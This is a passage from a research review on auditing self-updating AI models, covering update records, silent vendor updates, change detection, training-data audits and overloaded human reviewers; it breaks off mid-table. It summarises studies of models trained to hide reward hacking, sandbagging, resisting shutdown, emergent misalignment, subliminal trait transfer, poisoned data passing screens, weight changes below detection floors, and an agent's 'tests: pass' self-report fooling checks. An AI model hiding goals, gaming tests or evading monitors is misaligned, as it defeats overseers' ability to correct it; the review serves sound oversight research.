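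Careful reading is a poor way to detect tampering in logs. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked people and AI models whether anyone had tampered with them. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

A second record worked much better. The researchers' test environment separately recorded the messages between tool and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed, in a place the tool could not write to. A program then checked each record against the other. In runs whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and longer runs might be harder to reconcile.

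If the agent cannot alter the second record but its operator can, the record protects only against tampering by the agent. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of 708 exchanges, all of which matched their own. An outside validator who holds the fingerprints gives an update record similar protection.

None of these experiments involved a weight update, but updates could be recorded independently at two points. A new version can't take effect until a program saves its weights and the serving software loads them, and a separate recorder at each step could log the weights' hash. A loaded version with no entry in the update record would reveal an omission, and an entry for a version that no program saved would suggest that the entry was fabricated.

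Training data are harder to record independently when the model chooses them. In SEAL, people supply the passage and a separate program trains on the self-edit, so the program can log both directly. But the agent in Irregular's experiment handled the training and deployment itself. If such an agent also writes the record, investigators have to rely on its account of where the training data came from and why it chose them. A data store that logs every file the agent requests would give investigators a separate record to compare with the agent's.

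That account should include what the model rejected. When Cursor's pipeline was discarding examples with invalid commands, an accurate and complete list of the training data could still have omitted every example that revealed the fault. Public releases suggest that such records are far from standard. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 autonomous research systems, of which 83% came with code but only 38% with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Some developers may keep their seeds and logs private.

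### Matching safety tests to the model in use

Even a complete record would be of little use to the hospital if nobody could tell which version had answered its staff. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) investigates a public form of this problem, whether outsiders can connect a company's published safety tests to the model it serves. A silent update, a change that affects users without public disclosure, breaks that connection.

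They scored nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions cover version names, announcements of changes, differences between chatbots and developer interfaces, the retirement of old models, links between safety tests and versions, reproducibility, and outside monitoring. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Individual answers are more informative than these totals, which combine minor conveniences with essential evidence.

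| What the company provides | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 |
| A public list of the versions that general names refer to | 2 |
| A safety document that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the one tested | 0 |
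| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5 under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI did not specify which of these it had tested. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the model in use, reporting that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its results for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also had to trust Anthropic that the model provided under that name was the one it had tested.

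A model's name can stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. It announced those changes, so a careful customer could have tracked them, but a log that recorded only the name would not show which release was in use.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host models, including models made by others, on four criteria. Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the model's answers. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that companies could create the missing link if they chose to. A displayed hash is still the host's own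 statement about what its servers have loaded, but it commits the host to a claim that an inspector could later check.

One author assigned the scorecard's scores and the other checked that the evidence supported them, but nobody scored the companies independently. The evidence came from public documents and ordinary customer access, which Meta restricted for part of the study. A zero therefore means that outsiders could not find a link. It doesn't show that a company lacks accurate internal records or changed a model secretly. A court might obtain records that the public can't see. Outsiders have limited means to investigate because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid or could discourage independent testing.

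None of the questions was about self-modifying models. The finding probably applies even more strongly to them, because each update a model makes to itself creates another version that someone has to match to a test.

### Changes outside the weights

The hospital's assistant might have begun to help the intruder because someone edited its instructions. Even a perfect log of weight changes would not record that edit. A deployed system also includes filters, tools, settings, and rules for choosing which model answers a request, and companies can change any of these without changing the weights.

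In March and April 2026, users complained for six weeks that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three separate changes to the product, and the weights were not affected. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Another was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic said harmed code quality in combination with other instruction changes. Anthropic withdrew it after four days. The company's tests did not reproduce the reported problems at first, so an investigator with only the weight log and those test results might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

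Update records also don't show which model gave an answer when a product routes messages between models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tested a system in ChatGPT in 2025 that passed emotional or sensitive messages to a stricter model without notifying users. The switch applied to single messages, so one conversation could include answers from two models. Even if each model had a flawless update record, a user would not have known which record to consult. Investigators would need a log of which model gave each answer.

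Some changes are made without authorization. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok was running on altered instructions when it served users on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

A fingerprint of the whole system would cover such changes, but none of the 47 platforms in Azarang's survey records one by default. OpenAI has offered something similar, a code sent with each answer to identify the setup that produced it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names over two months, always with the same prompt, settings and account. Four of the names were dated versions that customers might expect to stay fixed, but each of these returned between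 37 and 163 different codes.

The weights did not necessarily change that often. OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes represent, and they may reflect different hardware or serving software. Chauvin and colleagues monitored one of the same dated versions in the second half of 2025 and detected no change in its output. The studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that many of the codes make little difference to users. Because the code changes constantly for unexplained reasons, it is no better than an unchanging name as evidence of whether the model changed.

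Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different changes. A large change in abilities or refusals would require new safety tests, a measurable drift in behavior would require updated documentation, and a change to instructions, filters or routing would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, so someone would still have to decide how large a change must be to trigger a duty.

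### Detecting unrecorded changes

Outsiders can sometimes detect an update that a company has not announced. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and tracked the probabilities the models gave for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for a lasting shift in their averages. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so the 37 cases remain unconfirmed.

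In laboratory tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Updates made with LoRA were much harder to detect. In a model with half a billion weights, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. LoRA takes little compute, so a model that updates itself often might well use it. But the experiments used a very low learning rate, and practical LoRA updates are often larger.

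Nagaraj proves that every method of this kind has a detection floor. A model's output probabilities change smoothly as its weights change, so a small enough change to the weights will move the output by less than any given test can measure. If δ is the smallest shift in output that the test can detect, and ε*(δ) is the size of the largest weight change that can escape it, then:

ε*(δ) > 0 for every δ > 0

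A more precise test may detect smaller changes to a model, but some changes will always be too small for it to detect. Nagaraj illustrated this on a toy model with 24 weights, making one change of size 0.01 and one of size 0.05 in each of 20 directions. With a detection threshold of 0.001, the test missed all the smaller changes and caught all the larger ones.

The theorem does not establish how large the blind spot is in a real model, how quickly it shrinks as tests improve, or whether the changes inside it matter. By definition, these changes barely affect the answers to the test questions. A change would be harmless if it affected every other answer just as little, but it could have a larger effect on a request that nobody tested, or many small changes could add up. Comparing the model with the approved version helps with accumulation but not with untested requests.

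Nagaraj also points out that companies have a reason not to report significant changes if they must halt the model for review each time they do. Nagaraj therefore recommends combining continuous monitoring with periodic direct inspection of the weights. An inspector who can compute the hash of the weights in use will detect a change to even a single weight, whatever its effect on the output. Monitoring helps inspectors decide when to inspect and what to look for, but it can't replace inspection.

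The suggested interval between inspections is the largest hidden change the inspector will tolerate, divided by the fastest rate at which hidden changes could accumulate. If the tolerance is 0.01 and the rate is at most 0.002 a day, inspections should take place at least every five days. But nobody can measure the rate if the changes are hidden, so the inspector has to assume a value. If that value is too low, the inspections will be too far apart.

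Inspectors also need to know that the weights they examine are the ones used to answer users. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss running a model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with proof of the exact weights and settings loaded. This would connect every answer to an entry in the update record. But it would require the company's cooperation and equipment that AI providers do not yet have at commercial scale, and a company that controlled the whole signing system could still issue false proofs.

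## Whether training data reveals what a model has learned

Suppose a court gives the hospital's investigators a complete and accurate update record. They can read every training example used in the update after which the coding assistant began to help intruders. If some examples explain how to break into a network, the investigators have a likely cause. If all of them are about network repairs, the investigators have to judge whether harmless-looking text could have led the assistant to help intruders. Experiments since 2025 indicate that such text can have this kind of effect, and that experts who read the data often cannot predict the result. None of these experiments involved a model that updated itself, so applying their findings to self-edits is an inference.

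### Looking for a planted goal

A data log is most useful when the data describes or demonstrates the behavior in question. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which four teams with different levels of access investigated a model with a secret goal. The model exploited flaws in its reward model, a program that scores answers during training. For example, it recommended movies and wrote numbers with pointless decimals because it had learned that the reward model gave higher scores to such answers. Its training also taught it to hide this.

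Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on open weights and published the data. The training had three stages:

1. The model trained on invented documents that described 52 flaws in reward models.
2. It trained on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of the flaws.
3. It trained on pairs in which the preferred answer kept the goal secret.

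After the third stage, an automated questioner almost never got the model to mention the flaws, even when the questioner already knew the secret. The documents from the first stage describe the flaws openly, so searching them would have given anyone a strong lead that questioning no longer provided. The documents also helped the researchers interpret the model's internal activity. One pattern appeared both when the model exploited a flaw and when it processed the documents. The researchers ran no auditing game of their own, so they could not tell whether the pattern would have led a team to the goal.

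Investigators who lack the training data often fail to identify what a model has learned. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Models trained on conversations demonstrating the behavior were harder to investigate than those trained on documents describing it. A data log would have made these harder cases much easier, because half of the 6,000 conversations used to plant each behavior demonstrated it. *AuditBench* did not give the investigator this data, so it does not measure how much it would have helped.

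Contests between human teams cannot give a reliable success rate either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether investigators could spot models that deliberately underperformed, had only one team of investigators and ten models. More importantly, in all of these studies someone planted the behavior and wrote data to match it. An update that goes wrong by accident may involve no such data.

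### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model with 32 billion weights. It did not appear when models were fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational.

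In the educational version, the requests stated a purpose for the insecure code, which was enough to prevent the broad effect. A log that kept the model's answers but dropped the requests would therefore omit what separated the harmful dataset from the harmless one. An investigator who had both datasets could also misjudge them, because a reviewer looking for security flaws would find plenty in each.

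One explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model could learn to limit its misbehavior to the narrow domain if training included a penalty based on how far its output probabilities moved. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave generally, and this general solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance. The examples were consistent with both lessons, so no one could have told from reading them which one the model would learn.

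The effect also depends heavily on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, nearly all of them with two random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. In three others, the effect was significant with only one seed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that when Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training early, the effect disappeared in one model but was only suppressed in another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and also found that susceptibility ranged from very low to very high. Two of the eight lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so some of their apparent misalignment may have been incompetence.

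What a model learns can depend on features of the data unrelated to its meaning, which a reviewer reading for content would probably miss. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers made the lengths comparable and kept the content, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

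These results support the argument in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that access to training data alone is usually not enough for an audit, because the same data can produce very different models. An investigator also needs the starting weights, the training settings and the random seed. The text alone is even less informative when a model is trained with reinforcement learning, the reward-based method in SEAL's outer loop. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning. A record of such training should therefore include the rewards and the rule used to assign them.

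### How well people and programs predict side effects

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that, unlike insecure code, do not look suspicious. The search favored datasets that made a small model more likely to show a chosen behavior, that resembled ordinary training material, and whose effect AI reviewers failed to predict. It produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each, covering eight behaviors that include resisting shutdown and recommending drunk driving. One dataset contains answers to everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

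Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to read a selection of 64 datasets and say which of the eight behaviors each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviors. When only the behavior the search had targeted counted as correct, the participants scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86% on the looser measure and 57% on the stricter one. It did better than the participants partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused.

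The participants were experts who knew that something was wrong with each dataset and had a list of eight possibilities. Someone who reviews a self-edit has neither advantage. However, the typical participant spent only 2.6 minutes on each dataset. The search also targeted effects that are hard to foresee, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates have surprising effects. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

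The effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets significantly raised the behavior in all five. Among the datasets that had fooled every AI reviewer, 53% did so. This result looks more encouraging for prediction than the insecure-code replication, but the researchers used different standards. Ye and colleagues counted any statistically significant rise, however small, while Schreiber and Goldstein looked for general misalignment that appeared with both seeds.

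A program designed for prediction can do better than a reader. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would increase a certain failure, such as deception or flattery. They scored forecasters by the chance that a case in which the failure did increase got a higher risk estimate than a case in which it did not. A coin flip scores 0.5. Leading AI models that simply read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers' own forecaster scored 0.801. It estimates the probability, p, as follows:

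p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

Here α is how often the failure followed earlier fine-tuning runs, and b is how often the model already showed it. An AI auditor reads the dataset and produces γ, a score for how coherently the data pushes toward this failure, and B, the highest such score for any failure. The weights w₀ to w₄ come from past cases. Of the auditor's two scores, the forecaster relied almost entirely on B, so a strong push toward any kind of misbehavior was a more useful predictor than resemblance to the failure in question. Someone who reviews a coding assistant's self-edits only for hacking could therefore miss a warning in examples of flattery.

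With a score of 0.801, the forecaster still makes many mistakes. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. In the original set, about 22% of cases were harmful. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds, among 1,000 cases with that mix it would correctly flag about 153 of the 220 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 236 harmless ones. Most of the harmful datasets also contained deliberate examples of misconduct, which makes the task easier than predicting from data with no visible fault. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecaster to clean real training data, the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

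Other methods measure a model's internal response to the data, without relying on a reader. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used such measurements to predict how fine-tuning on a dataset would shift a model's traits. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a related method that averages the model's internal activity on the data and adds that average back while the model answers test questions. In one test of a hidden bias about pandas, 63.4% of answers were biased after fine-tuning. Checks for keywords and meaning had predicted 0%. The new method had predicted 23.2%, which correctly warned of the bias but badly underestimated it. For one model, the method took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning, so a company could run it on every self-edit. An outside investigator would need access to the weights to run it.

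### Traits in data that does not mention them

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues trained a model on data with no meaningful connection to the trait it acquired. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names cats. Reading the lists would not help an investigator, because they contain nothing about cats.

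Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the two had started training from different random weights. A toy model shows why a shared base model could matter. It has two weights, u and v, both initially zero. It outputs the number u + v, and the strength of its preference for cats is v. Someone creates a teacher by raising v to 1, which also raises the output to 1. A student with the original weights then trains to match that output. Gradient descent raises u and v equally, because they affect the output equally, and stops when each is 0.5. The student's preference for cats has risen from 0 to 0.5, although it trained only on numbers. If the student came from a different base model, its output might instead depend on u and a third weight, w. Training would then raise u and w and leave v at zero.

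The same reasoning works for larger models if the teacher differs only slightly from the shared starting weights. Call the difference Δ, and let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimizes the squared error, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the change affected the outputs at all. This holds whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly explains that both models need the same internal structures connecting a bias to its side effects on the numbers.

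Later experiments showed that a shared base strengthens transfer but is not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models to prefer an animal, had them write numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the results for models with 160 million weights.

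| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

In another experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues screened the text for references to the animal, but the preference still passed to students with different bases, and same-base pairs had no consistent advantage. The teacher influenced the student through the probabilities, which a log might not keep even if it kept everything the student wrote.

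Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the matrices that LoRA adds, and that it vanished when they trained all of the weights. Tang and colleagues found it even when training all of the weights, though in a much smaller model, so a company should not treat full fine-tuning as protection. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on the instructions given to the student. One student, trained under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals under that instruction, but in only 0.9% under one that called it Qwen. Tests using only the Qwen instruction would have suggested that training had not made the model mention wolves more often.

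### When the teacher is an earlier version of the student

In SEAL, the model that writes a self-edit and the model that trains on it start with the same weights. Tang and colleagues found number sequences most effective under this condition. Sharing starting weights can be dangerous only if something makes the two models differ, because when they are identical in every respect, Δ is zero and there is nothing to pass on.

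One such difference is that the model writes a self-edit with a passage and an instruction in its prompt, then learns from the self-edit without them, much as the student in the cat experiment never saw the teacher's instruction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that an instruction works much like a fixed addition to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar addition. If the coding assistant writes self-edits from its conversations and a user has persuaded it to play a hacker, its notes on network repair could be accurate, contain nothing about hacking, and still make the updated model behave slightly more like the character. This is an inference from experiments that mostly planted harmless preferences, and a single self-edit may be too small to have the effect. However, in the training that used probabilities, Tang and colleagues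 found that a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the transfer they got from 20,000.

One version of a model may also train on study material that another version wrote. A company might discover that version 9 of the assistant is harmful, restore version 8, and keep the study material that version 9 wrote. Training version 8 on it could bring back some of the harmful behavior, even if reviewers had deleted every passage that mentioned hacking. Tang and colleagues found that numbers from an earlier stage of a model's development sometimes influenced later stages more than they influenced the stage that produced them, so testing material on one version does not show that it is safe for others. If this also holds for self-edits, the version that wrote the material and the full prompt it received may be more informative than the text. A reviewer could then justifiably reject a harmless-looking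 self-edit because of its source.

### What investigators can infer before and after harm

Before an update goes live, its data log provides better grounds for rejecting it than for approving it. A reviewer who finds instructions for break-ins in a self-edit has good reason to stop the update, but finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. Automatic screening is not conclusive either, since Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A company that relies on log review or automatic screening therefore also needs to test the updated model, under the instructions it will have in use and on subjects far from those in the data.

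Investigators have an important advantage after harm occurs because they know which behavior to explain. Once they have found the update that introduced it, they can repeat that update with and without a suspected batch of data. Suppose they train five copies of the assistant with the batch and five without it, and four of the copies trained with it help intruders while none of the others do. If the batch made no difference, all four of those copies would be in the group trained with it only about 2% of the time. Comparing a single pair of copies would prove little, since Schreiber and Goldstein got different results from the same data with different random seeds. Investigators also have to keep the rest of the training data the same, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect of poisoned data can depend on the clean data mixed with it.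 A batch could therefore be necessary for the harm without containing anything harmful.

Such an experiment can identify a cause without explaining how it worked. It is also less precise than tracing one answer to particular training examples, a separate problem that work such as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) addresses. If the data is missing, the weights may still provide clues. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified traits that student models had picked up, using only their LoRA updates and not the training data. This could help when a self-modifying model's record is incomplete, provided someone saved the weights before and after the change.

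Identifying a cause is useful even without a full explanation. Ye and colleagues mention that a dataset of business skills, which looked like ordinary training material, made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. That discovery led to better training for its successor, Opus 4.8. A developer could not make such a correction without knowing what data the model was trained on.

The evidence also affects what the employee who approved the assistant's update is accountable for. An employee who read forty conversations about network repairs and saw no danger did about as well as an expert could, so it would be unfair to blame them for not predicting break-ins from the text. But researchers have reported since 2025 that ordinary-looking data can have harmful effects, so a company that let the assistant train on its own material cannot plausibly say that nobody could have known of the risk.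 The company would have to explain why it considered reading the data a sufficient check.

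## Whether reviewers can understand updates as fast as they arrive

An employee who had only that update to consider could quickly read its forty conversations about network repairs, test the new version and write down a reason for approving it. But the same employee may have approved a hundred updates that week, and a model that writes its own updates can produce them faster than people can examine them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that beyond a certain rate nobody can answer for an individual change, even if someone has approved every one.

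### Authority and capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar have in mind companies whose AI agents write software. Automated tests check each change, and then a person approves it. Someone has authority over a decision if the organization recognizes them as entitled to make it, whether or not they understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what went into the change, what it does and how it might fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the material, so even an expert can lack it when the queue is long. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both:

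Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Here D is the decision and E is anyone who might answer for it. In a responsibility vacuum, a reviewer with enough time might have foreseen the harm, whereas in Matthias's responsibility gap nobody could have.

Reviewers can examine every change as long as the number of decisions that need approval each day (G) is no greater than the number they can properly verify (H). Once G exceeds τH, they have too little time to understand each decision. They still approve changes, but their approval no longer depends on understanding them. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. The threshold, τ, varies with the difficulty of the decisions and the reviewers' expertise and tools.

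The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its central claim needs little evidence, because a fast enough machine will make decisions faster than any fixed number of reviewers can review them. But a company can't use the argument to determine whether it has crossed the threshold, and Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data for their further claim that review collapses suddenly instead of getting gradually worse. They also limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. Updates to the hospital's assistant would qualify, since restoring the old weights would not undo a break-in.

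### Forty updates a day

Suppose the assistant makes 40 self-updates a day and a reviewer needs 90 minutes to understand each one. Understanding them all would take 60 hours of reviewer time a day. The company has two reviewers with six hours each, so they can cover eight updates. It would need ten reviewers to keep up. If the two must decide on all 40, they have 18 minutes for each.

Suppose reviewers approve 40 updates, eight after studying them and 32 because the tests passed. The log would record each approval with a name, a time, the hash of the new version and a passing score. An investigator could not tell from the log which eight the reviewers had studied.

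Records in existing products have the same weakness. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined 121 documents covering four AI coding tools, the software platform GitHub, and providers' terms. According to the documentation, GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or what they checked. Some providers' terms make users responsible for checking the AI's output, yet Farrag and Saber found no record that would show a user had done so. One GitHub control requires a person to click a button before automated processes run on an agent's code. GitHub advises reading the code first, but the person can click without reading it. The study relied on published documents and did not observe reviewers.

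A company could also log how long each reviewer had the material open. That would expose someone who approved 32 updates in ten minutes, but it wouldn't prove that a reviewer who spent 90 minutes on an update understood it.

Ninety minutes may be too short to review a weight update. Experts who read training data often fail to predict its effects, and if reading can't reveal what an update does, more time won't help a reviewer who relies on it. The number of updates is also a poor measure of the work. Cursor's Composer changes about five times a day, fewer than the eight updates the two reviewers could cover, but each change draws on billions of tokens, which nobody could read in 90 minutes.

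### Whether more tests help

A company whose reviewers fall behind will probably add automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can widen the gap between approval and understanding. Test results are quicker to read than the change itself, so busy reviewers turn to them first. If a new test report takes ten minutes to read, the reviewers in the example have eight minutes left for the self-edit. Over time they may stop examining the self-edits and get worse at doing so, which lowers H.

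The results may also be based on weak evidence. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples, a program looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's output and treats them as proof that the tests ran. If a change approved this way caused harm, the reviewer would point to the test system, which had relied on the agent's own report, and investigators would find no one who had understood the change. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that tests catch errors, so a new test could make an update safer while leaving its approver less able to answer for it.

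This argument is more convincing for code than for weights. A programmer who relies on a passing test skips a more direct check, which is reading the code. Nobody can read billions of weights, so the best evidence about an updated model is often its behavior. Comparing the old and new versions' answers side by side could help a reviewer understand the update, although a single passing score would not.

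Reviewers also say that passing tests isn't enough for them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about changes that had passed every automated check. If a change was meant to reorganize code without altering its behavior, 52.3% said they would probably accept a person's version without further explanation, but only 19.7% said so for an AI's. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. The question about AI always came second and mentioned an explanation from a person, which may have exaggerated the difference. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and people with 40 changes waiting may be less careful than they expect.

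Besides reporting a pass or a failure, automated reviewers can comment on particular faults, which gives people something to investigate. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that output per engineer at the company grew by 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck. After Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer, the share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. People still approve the changes. But the figures come from an announcement of a product that Anthropic sells, and they don't measure what the approvers understood.

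### How people review changes made by AI

The measurements below all come from pull requests (proposed software changes that other people can inspect before accepting), not from weight updates. Code is easier to read than a weight update, so reviewers of self-edits would probably find it harder to keep up than code reviewers do.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. It found no recorded review for 61.4%, only AI reviewers for another 22.7%, and visible human participation in the remaining 15.9%. In projects where AI-written and human-written changes could be compared, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% and 30.8%, counting unreviewed changes in both totals. However, about 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with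 2% on human-written changes. Some people may also have read changes without commenting, which the study could not detect.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers become less careful with experience. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code over about seven months in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

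Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation: people looked less closely after many uneventful reviews. They point out that the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. However, the coding agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality. Reviewers would approve better code more often and comment on it less, so the results do not show that they became careless.

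Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a more encouraging trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Both findings could be true, because projects might be reviewing more changes but each one less thoroughly. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such results can reverse with a reasonable change in method. For 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. AI-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if those developers count as independent reviewers, and less if they don't. It is similarly unclear whether an approval in an update record counts as independent when the engineer who gave it also set up the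 self-training.

The closest evidence on deployed models comes from hospitals. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) used the term to describe upkeep that no profession takes on, before Romanchuk and Bondar used it. They interviewed 21 experts, nearly all of whom knew that medical models can become less accurate over time. Monitoring was mostly improvised, and one health system had begun by checking its models once a year. One interviewee recalled a laboratory computer system that gave wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed by chance. Giving reviewers more time would not fix this unless someone also had the job of checking.

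### One owner for many updates

Romanchuk and Bondar identify three options. A company can slow the changes until people can keep up, make someone answerable for a whole batch, or let the system release changes itself and accept liability for any harm. In the example, slowing down would mean eight updates a day, or one daily update trained on all the new material. A single daily update would give reviewers only one version to test, but SEAL gained less accuracy when it learned from many passages at once.

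The table compares individual approval with batch ownership for the company in the example.

| | Approval of each update | One owner for the day's batch |
|---|---|---|
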